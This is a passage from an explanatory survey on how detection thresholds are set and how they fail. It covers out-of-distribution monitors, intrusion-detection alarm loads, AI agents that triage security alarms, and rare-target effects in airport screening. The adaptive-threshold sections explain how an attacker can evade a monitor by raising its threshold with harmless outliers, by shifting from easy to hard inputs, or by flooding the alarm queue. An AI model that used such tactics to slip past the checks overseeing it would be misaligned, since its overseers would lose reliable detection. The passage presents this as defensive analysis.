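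A more cautious designer can use the minimax rule, which chooses the threshold with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The rule gives almost no guidance without some limit on what threats can look like, because the worst threat might have the same scores as harmless inputs. The best policy would then be to flag everything or flag nothing, depending on the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. The designer therefore has to assume a limit, such as a minimum distance from familiar inputs or a minimum d′.

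If the base rate is also unknown, the minimax threshold is the one at which the false-alarm rate times the loss from a false alarm equals the miss rate times the loss from a miss. The expected loss is then the same whatever the base rate is. In the worked example, with a d′ of 2 and a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, this threshold is about −0.47. The monitor then misses 0.7% of threats but flags 68% of harmless inputs. If only one input in 1,000 is a threat, a million inputs produce about 680,000 false alarms. Having no monitor would mean missing 1,000 threats, which is as bad as 100,000 false alarms. Minimax therefore makes sense when threats might be common, but it is a bad rule for an operator who has good reason to think they are rare.

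The remaining option is to collect stand-ins for the unknown. Outlier exposure, which *AP-OOD* (2026) describes and builds on, trains a detector on a large and varied collection of other material, such as general web text for a language task. The same paper notes that it is hard to find outliers that fully represent those the detector will meet in use. Stand-ins can also make a test too easy. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, corrected an earlier version in which the training outliers shared categories with the test outliers, so detecting the "unknown" was ordinary classification.

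In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) remove some classes from the familiar data, retrain the network on the rest and treat the removed classes as unknown. They repeat this with different selections and choose the detector's internal settings that work best on average. In every comparison, the resulting AUROC was within four points of that from tuning on the benchmark's own outliers, and sometimes higher. For some detectors, tuning on images of random noise worked much worse. One detector separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 72% after tuning on noise and 86% after tuning on removed classes. The choice of tuning set could also change which detector ranked first. However, these experiments optimised AUROC, so they do not show where to put the final threshold.

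### The experiment of Dang and colleagues

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested the placement of the threshold directly in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. They built 24 monitors by combining three collections of familiar images, two neural networks for each collection, and four scores: the highest class probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, and a method that checks whether an image's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. Each monitor had to reject images that the network had misclassified, whether or not the images were unfamiliar.

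The researchers tested every monitor against nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images from new classes, three were changed conditions (brightness, blur and pixelation), and three were adversarial attacks. They set the threshold on each of four kinds of tuning data, then tested it on fresh familiar images mixed with fresh examples of the threat.

They also compared two measures of a good threshold. F1 combines the hit rate with alarm precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

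F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate).

The g-mean combines the hit rate with the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts:

g-mean = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

With 24 monitors, 9 threats, 4 kinds of tuning data and 2 measures, the experiment produced 1,728 outcomes.

In early trials, tuning with plain F1 set the threshold so low in 116 of 864 runs that the monitor rejected every image in the test. The cause was the mix of examples in the tuning data. If 80% of the examples are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8 and a hit rate of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. A useful monitor that catches 75% of errors with 10% false alarms has an F1 of only 0.85. On the g-mean, the first monitor scores 0 and the second 0.82. The researchers kept F1 in the main experiment but duplicated examples from the smaller group until errors made up between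 40% and 60% of the tuning data.

| Tuning data | Result |
|---|---|
| Familiar images only | Better than adding the other eight threats when tuning with g-mean, worse with F1 |
| Familiar images and the actual threat | Best of the four |
| Familiar images and the other eight threats | Helped with F1, did harm with g-mean |
| Familiar images and all nine threats | No reliable difference from leaving the actual threat out |

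Tuning on the actual threat worked best, but it requires examples that a designer facing an unknown threat doesn't have. Once the tuning data included eight other threats, adding the actual one made no reliable difference, because the others outweighed it. Dang and colleagues compared the two most promising options for a designer with no knowledge of the threat: tuning on familiar images with g-mean, and tuning on familiar images plus other threats with the balanced F1. The first option did better on g-mean and neither was reliably better on F1, so they recommend familiar images with g-mean.

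An example from the experiment suggests that the pool of other threats did not help because the threats differed so much. Some moved images far from the training data without causing errors, while others caused errors through invisible changes. Together they spread the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions so widely that the best threshold for the pool did not suit any single threat.

The recommendation is sensible, but it covers less than it seems to. "Familiar data alone" here includes images that the network got wrong, so the tuning data contained labelled examples of what the monitor had to catch. A monitor that looks for attacks has no such examples in its harmless traffic. The statistical tests compare rankings, so they show which option tends to rank higher but not by how much it is better. G-mean does not account for the base rate or for how bad each kind of error is. For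 two bell curves of equal width, it always puts the threshold midway between them. In the worked example the midpoint is 1.0, which is right if a miss is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms but worse than having no monitor if a miss is as bad as only 100.

The good results that Mondal and colleagues later got with removed classes fit the earlier paper's suggestion that closely related stand-ins might do better than a random pool. Tehabsim and colleagues found that stand-ins can also do harm. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful prompts in one detector's comparison set with prompts resembling one family of attack, then reset the threshold to 5% false alarms. On one chat model, the hit rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another chat model, the targeted family became harder to detect, and the average for the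 others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

### A separate threshold for each class

Setting the threshold at a single quantile of the scores of all familiar inputs works badly when scores differ between classes. The most common class dominates the sample, so the threshold can accept 99% of all familiar inputs while rejecting much of a rare class. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class, at a quantile of the scores of the familiar inputs that the classifier assigns to it.

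Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, did this for microscope slides of mouse liver. Their system was trained on healthy tissue and several kinds of lesion, and had to flag anything else as unknown. They left dying cells and slide preparation flaws out of training and used them as the unknowns.

| Error | One threshold | One threshold per class |
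|---|---|---|
| Known lesions flagged as unknown | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Unknown findings labelled as known lesions | 0.69% | 10.51% |
| Abnormal tissue labelled as healthy | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| Healthy tissue labelled as abnormal | 0.32% | 0.35% |

Class thresholds removed most of the needless "unknown" labels, but the system then mistook many more unknown findings for known lesions. Part of this change comes from looser settings, because the researchers chose the accepted share separately for each method, at 98.6% with one threshold and 99.6% with class thresholds.

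This exchange suits the application because a pathologist examines abnormal tissue whatever its label. It would not suit a monitor that lets known classes pass without inspection, since unknown findings would pass with them. Separate thresholds also need enough examples of each class. If a class has only 50 calibration inputs, its smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so the monitor cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% for that class and still flag anything.

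### Thresholds that change during use

Once a monitor is running, people can label the unfamiliar inputs that arrive. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses these labels to control the miss rate directly. Experts label every input the monitor flags and a small random sample of those it accepts. The monitor estimates its miss rate from the labels and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then chooses the threshold that accepts as many familiar inputs as possible while keeping the estimate plus the margin under a limit.

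The random sample of accepted inputs is essential because, if experts saw only flagged inputs, misses would go unrecorded and the monitor could appear to have none. When experts check one accepted input in five, each unfamiliar input they find in the sample counts as five misses.

In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) extended the method to retrain the score as well as move the threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they report that fixed 95% thresholds miss 32% to 91% of unfamiliar images, depending on the test. Both adaptive methods kept misses below 5% while the kind of unfamiliar image stayed the same. Retraining the score eventually let the monitor accept more familiar images at that limit, over 40% more when retraining started from the energy score.

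This approach requires a lot of labelling at the start, because the monitor flags everything until it has received enough unfamiliar inputs. Even if it misses none, it needs 59 unfamiliar inputs before one can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. In these experiments, 20% of the stream was unfamiliar, so about 300 inputs would include 59 unfamiliar ones. If only one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, experts would have to label about 59,000 inputs.

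A threshold learned from earlier unfamiliar inputs can also be wrong for later ones. Yamada and colleagues changed the type of unfamiliar image after 50,000 inputs. When the new images were harder to tell from familiar ones, misses rose above the 5% limit until the monitor had collected enough new examples. In one such test, the version that retrained its score initially exceeded the limit by more than the version that moved only the threshold, because its score had become specialised to the earlier images. Using only recent labels sped up recovery, but left fewer examples and so required a wider margin. The proof that misses stay within the limit covers a more cautious variant of the method, and it assumes that the type of unfamiliar input doesn't change and that the labels are correct.

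Systems that update without human labels face a further risk because they learn from their own decisions. Tang and colleagues warn that early mistakes in a stream of images are hard to correct and tend to spread, as known classes break into fragments and false new classes multiply. Their system updates its thresholds using only new classes that have become well established.

An attacker could cause such errors on purpose. Suppose a monitor resets its threshold every 10,000 inputs so that 99% of recent traffic falls below it. In the worked example, the threshold starts at 2.33 and the monitor catches 37% of familiar threats. An attacker then sends 100 strange but harmless inputs with very high scores. These fill the top 1% of the sample, the threshold rises to about 3.8, and the monitor catches fewer than 4% of the threats that follow. Human labels would not prevent this, because reviewers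 would correctly label the 100 inputs as harmless.

An attacker can exploit a threshold based on the estimated miss rate in a different way, by first sending many unfamiliar inputs that are easy to catch. The estimated miss rate falls, the monitor relaxes its threshold, and the attacker switches to inputs that are hard to catch. The experiments with changing images involved no attacker, but the change from easy to hard unfamiliar images had the same effect.

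## What intrusion detection shows about rare attacks and alarm volume

For more than forty years, computer security teams have been setting thresholds against opponents who adapt. An intrusion detection system reads records of activity on a computer or network and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. The two basic designs are signature detection and anomaly detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes signature detection as deciding in advance what bad behaviour looks like and searching for it. A signature system therefore lets unfamiliar activity pass. Anomaly detection treats everything unusual as suspect, so it flags unfamiliar activity.

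An input either matches a signature or doesn't, but the signature's writer chooses how general to make it, and that choice works like a threshold. Axelsson points out that a more general signature catches more variants of an attack and raises more false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules, found that rules matching general characteristics, which people believe widen coverage, significantly increase analysts' workload. An analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described a signature that searched for "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm.

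### Axelsson's calculation

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the threat is. Suppose a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

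Axelsson applied this to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it produces a million audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate p is then 20 in a million. With hit rate h and false-alarm rate f,

alarm precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

If the system catches 70% of intrusions and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is 58%. The table shows precision at higher false-alarm rates.

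| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day, scoring each record | False alarms a day, scoring groups of ten records | Alarms that are real, at a 70% hit rate | Alarms that are real, at a 100% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 58% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.14% | 0.20% |

Axelsson counts alarms per group of ten records, which he calls an event, so his installation has 100,000 events a day. This grouping doesn't change the precision. A perfect hit rate would produce only 1.4 times as many real alarms, while the false-alarm rate can differ between systems by a factor of a thousand. He concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detection system.

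In the two-curve model, a hit rate of 70% with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires a d′ of about 4.8. The monitor in the earlier worked example, with a d′ of 2, would miss almost 99% of attacks at that false-alarm rate.

Axelsson calls his base rates subjective, and he took the figure of ten records per intrusion from a study of traces left on only one type of Unix system. He also admits that the choice of unit matters. If each user's whole day counts as a single case, two intrusions among 24 users give a base rate of 1 in 12. But each user generates about 4,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event becomes about 4% per user, and the installation still gets about one false alarm a day. Larger units help only if the combined evidence separates attacks from ordinary work better than single events do.

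Axelsson called for a precision of about half because he thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore a less reliable system. He based this assumption on studies of industrial plants, since nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The cost formula allows a lower precision. An alarm with a 2% chance of being real is worth investigating if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a needless investigation, and a breach can easily be that bad.

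Every anomaly detector in Axelsson's comparison had a false-alarm rate at least ten times what he required. The best signature system in a large US military evaluation came close to meeting his requirement, but the systems in that evaluation detected a much smaller share of attacks they had not seen before.

### Why anomaly detection struggled outside the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but hardly anyone ran them on working networks. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argue that this is partly because machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble none of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to treat its sample as a complete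 picture of normal traffic.

No such sample is complete, because network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change within minutes. Sommer and Paxson also compared the consequences of mistakes with those in other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but with intrusion detection every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and every missed attack may do serious damage.

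Their most useful point is that an anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but an operator needs to know whether that activity is harmful. They called this the semantic gap. Whether something is harmful often depends on local policy. Heavy file sharing may break the rules in one organisation and be routine in another, and an operator can't tell which from the traffic alone.

Finally, researchers could not evaluate their detectors properly. Real traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely release it, and the standard public datasets were about ten years old and partly artificial. Sommer and Paxson still saw a role for machine learning in intrusion detection. They advised researchers to target a narrow class of attacks and to work out why a detector succeeds or fails, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

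These criticisms still hold, but some of them also apply to signatures. In the most detailed measurements since then, the alarms came from hand-written rules, and most were also for activity that nobody needed to stop.

### The alarm budget

An operator who knows neither the harm from a miss nor the nature of the next attack does usually know how many alarms the staff can investigate. Write N for the number of inputs per day and C for the number of investigations the staff can complete. The expected number of alarms must satisfy

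N × (p × h + (1 − p) × f) ≤ C.

When threats are very rare, this is nearly the same as f ≤ C / N. A team that monitors 100,000 events a day and can investigate 20 alarms in that time needs a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 5,000. The operator can then use the quantile rule to set the threshold from harmless traffic alone.

The budget can easily require a higher threshold than the cost formula gives. Suppose the worked example's million inputs, with their 1,000 familiar threats, arrive in one day. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold is 2.15, which produces about 16,000 alarms. A team that can investigate only 500 alarms a day has to raise the threshold to about 3.35, where the monitor catches 9% of the familiar threats and 0.2% of the unfamiliar ones.

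The investigation budget also implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A threshold of 3.35 would be the best choice if a miss were only about nine times as bad. An organisation that believes a miss is 100 times as bad, but funds only 500 investigations, is being inconsistent. If the threshold were lowered slightly from 3.35, about one in ten of the additional alarms would be real, so hiring another reviewer is worthwhile if catching one threat justifies ten investigations.

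Even when the average number of alarms is within the budget, a backlog can build up because alarms arrive unevenly. Many teams rank alarms and investigate from the top until they run out of time. This raises the threshold on busy days, so an attack that would have been investigated on a quiet day may go uninvestigated.

### What fills the queue

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, measured the alarm load at a supercomputing centre in Illinois that had a security team of nine. The centre's network monitoring tool raised more than 115 million alarms between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. If each investigation takes ten minutes, nine people investigating for eight hours can complete about 430, which is under 2% of even the lower daily figure. The centre could cope only because software grouped many alarms and, from 2020, automatically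 blocked some of the sources.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alarms from the last twenty months by cause.

| Cause | Share of alarms |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Attempted attacks that failed | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The precision of this monitor is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as real, and over 27% if failed attempts also count. Published precision figures mean little unless they state which attacks count as real. The 0.01% is also less reliable than one would expect from millions of alarms, because it is based on 1,114 alarms from three attacks, and 1,101 of those alarms came from a single compromised database server. Another of the three attacks produced one alarm, on a day when the centre received 24,921.

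Analysts call the third row of the table benign triggers. The rule works as intended, but the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled security scan or an outside company hired to test the defences. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of his centre's alarms were false positives, but the interviews suggest that most alarms described this way are benign triggers. Raising a threshold removes alarms with weak evidence, so it may not remove benign triggers, which can match the rule perfectly. Removing them takes knowledge of the organisation, such as a list of the machines that are supposed to run scans.

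The centre missed attacks despite having too many alarms. In the Illinois data, four of the eleven successful attacks triggered no useful network alarm, and the centre learned of them from users or other sources. In several of these cases, someone had logged in with a stolen account and done little that was visible on the network. No threshold on network data would separate such a login from that of a researcher working abroad. In one case, the intruder used the account to mine cryptocurrency. The team wrote a rule to detect that behaviour, and it caught a later incident. Signature detection often improves this way, after a new kind of attack has succeeded at least once.

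Combining weak signals can work better than moving the threshold on any one of them. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined alarms from several sources at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. This is an excellent result, although it can't account for attacks that nobody detected.

### AI agents that investigate alarms

Since 2025, companies and researchers have tested AI agents that do much of the work of investigating alarms. The agents look up related records and recommend whether to dismiss an alarm or pass it to a person. If they are accurate, they enlarge the alarm budget, which allows a lower threshold on the original monitor.

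Two studies suggest that agents make security analysts more productive. Bono (2025), at Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of the company's agent for suspicious emails. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) estimated that an agent at a university security centre saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time, compared with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

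In the university study, analysts reused the agent's text in 91% of 108 cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. The agent labeled 40 cases uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looked suspicious in isolation. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the agent had no way to look up how common they were.

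Accuracy tests give much more varied results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five common agent designs 1,247 alarms from a recorded network, 225 of which belonged to attacks. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alarms, often because the agents treated an empty search as evidence of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alarms when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

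The researchers then built an agent system called AIDA, which requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm than the earlier designs did. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alarms and passed 18.4% of all alarms to people. The debate may not be the main reason for these results. On a subset of 300 alarms, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, and adding the other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one. The investigating agent was already instructed to treat a search that found nothing as inconclusive.

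The test was also easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Passing on every alarm from those two rules, without AI, would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. The other five attack alarms came from different kinds of attack, and AIDA missed four of them. Five is too few for a firm conclusion, but a designer worried about unfamiliar attacks should find that result more informative than the overall score.

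Test sets also contain a far higher share of attacks than real queues do. In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon Web Services agent caught 97.1% of attacks and dismissed 73.4% of harmless alarms, but 60% of the test cases were attacks. The table shows what precision would be if one alarm in 10,000 were real, roughly the share in Illinois, and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

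| Agent | Attacks caught | Harmless alarms passed on | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begimher and colleagues | 97.1% | 26.6% | 84% | 0.04% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of the five common designs | 59.6% | 0.1% | 99% | 6% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 96.9% | 1.2% | 95% | 0.8% |

An agent with low precision can still be useful if people can handle the remaining alarms. From 24,000 harmless alarms a day, the Amazon agent would leave about 6,400 and AIDA about 280, the latter few enough for nine analysts to investigate. The 0.1% figure for the common design comes from one false alarm among 1,022 harmless cases, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

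Small tests cannot establish the low false-alarm rates that a large queue requires. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 caught four of five attacks in one dataset and raised no false alarms on 30 harmless cases. A system with a false-alarm rate of 9% would have about a 6% chance of also raising none on 30 harmless cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

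An agent's own threshold matters most when no person reviews what it dismisses. Microsoft says its email agent resolves false positives itself and escalates only malicious cases. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* extends that agent, in preview, to some alarms about user accounts and cloud services. If such an agent wrongly closes an alarm about a real attack, the attack may get no further attention, however low the threshold on the monitor that raised the alarm.

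### When the attacker responds to the threshold

The calculations so far treat the base rate as fixed, but it depends partly on whether attackers expect to get caught. The simplest model of this is an inspection game. For each case, the defender decides whether to investigate and the attacker decides whether to attack, and neither sees the other's choice first.

An investigation costs the defender k. A successful attack costs the defender L, which is larger than k, and gains the attacker g. Investigating an attack prevents the loss, and the attacker pays a penalty q. Each cell gives the defender's result and then the attacker's.

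| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | −k, −q | −k, 0 |
| Do not investigate | −L, g | 0, 0 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the defender always investigates, the attacker stops attacking, which makes investigating a waste of money, but if the defender never investigates, the attacker always attacks. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

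Let x be the probability that the defender investigates. An attack earns the attacker (1 − x) × g − x × q on average, and staying away earns zero. Setting the two equal gives

x = g / (g + q).

Let y be the probability of an attack. Investigating costs the defender k whatever happens, and not investigating costs y × L on average. These are equal when

y = k / L.

If g is 10, q is 90, k is 1 and L is 500, the defender investigates 10% of cases and the attacker attacks in 0.2% of all cases. The attack rate depends only on the defender's costs, so a harsher penalty reduces the number of investigations needed but does not change the attack rate. Cheaper investigations reduce the attack rate.

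The defender does better by publicly and credibly committing to investigate a fixed share of cases. Without this commitment, the defender loses an average of 1 per case in equilibrium, the same as when investigating every case. A defender who commits to investigating slightly more than 10% of cases deters every attack and loses only a little over 0.1 per case. The commitment is hard to keep because, once attacks stop, ending the investigations looks like an obvious way to reduce that loss.

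Suppose the defender now has a monitor with a d′ of 2 and investigates every alarm and nothing else. The attacker is indifferent when the hit rate is 10%, which puts the threshold at about 3.28. The defender then investigates only about one harmless case in 1,900. That threshold is also the defender's best choice only if the attack rate is about 1 in 48,000, compared with 1 in 500 without the monitor. A hit rate of 10% would look terrible in a laboratory test, but it can be enough when the penalty is large.

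But this deters only attacks that the monitor recognises. At the same threshold, the monitor catches about 0.3% of the unfamiliar attacks from the worked example, so an attacker who can use them expects to keep nearly the whole gain. Attackers would switch to these attacks, and the monitor would then catch very few, which could be mistaken for a sign that few were happening.

Checking some unflagged cases at random is a partial answer, because an attacker cannot avoid a random check by looking ordinary. It also lets the defender estimate the miss rate. To deter the unfamiliar attack in this example, the defender would have to check nearly 10% of all cases, almost 200 times as many as the monitor alone sends for investigation. The checks also fail if the investigator can't recognise the attack on close inspection.

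Deterrence may be a poor model for much of the attack traffic that reaches a network. The automatic system in Illinois blocked attempts from 721,169 addresses in 223 countries and regions, and about three-quarters of the addresses were active for only one day. An attacker who loses only an address has a q close to zero, and under the formula the defender should then investigate nearly everything. Automatic blocking is more practical here because it makes k very small.

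### Waiting, and floods of false alarms

A defender can also wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best waiting time and a simpler rule that does not plan as far ahead. In simulations, the simpler rule performed better than two common alternatives, the Bayes policy and "m-strike" policies. An m-strike policy responds after a set number of alarms.

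Waiting helps because each additional independent alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion. With Axelsson's base rate, the odds against an intrusion start at about 50,000 to 1. An alarm from a system with a 70% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 70, which raises the probability to only 0.14%. If three independent checks with these rates all raise alarms about the same activity, the probability rises to 87%.

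Real alarms are often far from independent. A scheduled scan that triggers a rule once will probably trigger it again, and the repetition adds hardly any evidence of an attack. Waiting also gives an intruder time to act. In the attack on the Illinois database server, the intruder connected at 3:42 a.m. and was downloading files to the server two minutes later. Waiting works much better for slow misuse of an account than for a break-in.

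An attacker may also try to use up the alarm budget by causing large numbers of false alarms. Suppose a team normally receives 500 alarms a day, which is the most it can investigate. If an attacker adds 4,500 that look equally serious, and the team picks at random, each real alarm has a 10% chance of being investigated. The monitor's hit rate has not changed, but the team now stops a tenth as many attacks. Raising the threshold until the queue is back to 500 may be what the attacker wants, because it also discards real alarms with moderate scores.

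It is usually better to group related alarms, limit how much of the queue any one source can occupy, and reserve some investigations for cases chosen at random. A sudden flood of alarms is also worth investigating. But grouping loses information. The Illinois centre's software combined many scanning alarms into summaries that left out which machines the attacker had targeted. The researchers had to recover the targets from connection logs, which the centre could keep for only two years.

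## What airport screening shows about people looking for rare threats

A person who inspects images or reviews alarms also applies a threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. It is the amount of evidence the person needs before reporting a threat. The criterion shifts with experience, especially with how often threats turn up, and a manager can't set it directly as an engineer can set a threshold in software. Much of the research on this began with concern about airport screeners, who look at thousands of harmless bags for every dangerous one.

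The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for targets in a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013). Wolfe and a larger team repeated the comparison in 2007 with X-ray images of packed bags, and the miss rate rose from 20% when half the bags held a target to 46% when 2% did.

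Trained professionals also miss more threats when threats are rare. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport officers five sets of bags to check for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers found more of the threats in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, studied specialists who read mammograms. The specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

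### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

A higher miss rate could mean that people demand more evidence when threats are rare (a stricter criterion), or that they become worse at telling threats from harmless objects (lower sensitivity). Most of the evidence favours the first explanation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect for psychology. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably on either measure.

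The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis. Most of the "rare" conditions had targets in 2–5% of images, far more often than real weapons appear at a checkpoint.

Most of these studies also have a problem in how they measured sensitivity, because the formula for d′ assumes that the threat and harmless curves are equally wide. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) found that d′ fell when professional screeners deliberately loosened their criterion, while a measure that allows for unequal widths did not change. For X-ray images, the threat curve seems to be nearly twice as wide as the harmless one, possibly because some prohibited items are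 much harder to see than others. If so, tightening the criterion should raise d′, and a d′ that stays level as threats become rare could hide a real loss of sensitivity. Sterchi and colleagues point out that the 2013 study of airport officers even found a lower d′ when threats were rare.

Some loss of detection would make sense when threats are rare, because people also stop searching sooner. A searcher has to decide whether each object is a threat and, separately, when to stop looking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people look at fewer objects per image and answer "no threat" faster as targets become rarer. A screener who never looks at the weapon will usually miss it, even if they would need very little evidence to report it.

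### When a stricter criterion is a mistake

Under the optimal-threshold formula, searchers should also become stricter when threats are rare, if everything else stays the same. For a searcher with a d′ of 2 for whom both errors are equally bad, the best threshold misses 16% of the threats when half of the bags hold one, and 83% when 2% do. The volunteers in the 2007 experiment missed only 46%. With the same d′ and threats in 2% of bags, that would be the ideal miss rate if a miss were about eight times as bad as a false alarm. So people did become stricter, but by less than they should have if they simply wanted to make as few errors as possible.

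Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag. If one bag in a million contains a bomb and a miss is a million times as bad as a needless search, rarity and harm cancel out, and a screener who requires more evidence before searching a bag because bombs are rare is making a serious mistake. If a miss were only 10,000 times as bad, a fairly strict criterion would be correct. The miss rate alone therefore isn't enough to judge whether screeners are making poor decisions.

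How often a target appears affects people more than the consequences of missing it, and this looks like a defect. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. An employer's warning that a missed bomb would be a catastrophe probably influences screeners less than the thousands of harmless bags they have just seen.

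### Threats that screeners have hardly ever seen

Particular kinds of threat can be extremely rare even where threats as a whole are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs studied this in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. They used data from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage, because no laboratory could have run enough trials. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

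This is the closest evidence there is on threats that searchers almost never encounter, but it comes from people playing a game. Players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so low hit rates could reflect either a strict criterion or poor recognition. The game also told players what to look for, so the items were rare but not unknown. A weapon that nobody has described to the screener could well be harder to find.

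Experiments suggest that how well people spot unfamiliar weapons depends on how unfamiliar the weapons are. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 people practise finding four knives, then replaced those knives with four others. The hit rate fell only from 80% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the new knives about as often as the old ones, but were less likely to recognise them after looking.

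Madhavan and colleagues found a much larger loss with broken glass and metal tools, which few people think of as weapons. When students searched for the same items they had practised on, their d′ was between about 2 and 2.6. In a second experiment, the items changed after practice and d′ was about 1 or less. That experiment also varied how many practice bags contained weapons, but after practice, 20% of every student's bags held one.

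| Practice bags containing weapons | New weapons found | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% | 56% | 19% |
| 20% | 48% | 17% |

Practice with many weapons seems to have made the students more willing to report a weapon but no better at recognising one, since sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. With only 11 students in each group, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same number of practice weapons for everyone, the hit rates no longer differed reliably, but the students who had practised only on bags with weapons still raised the most false alarms.

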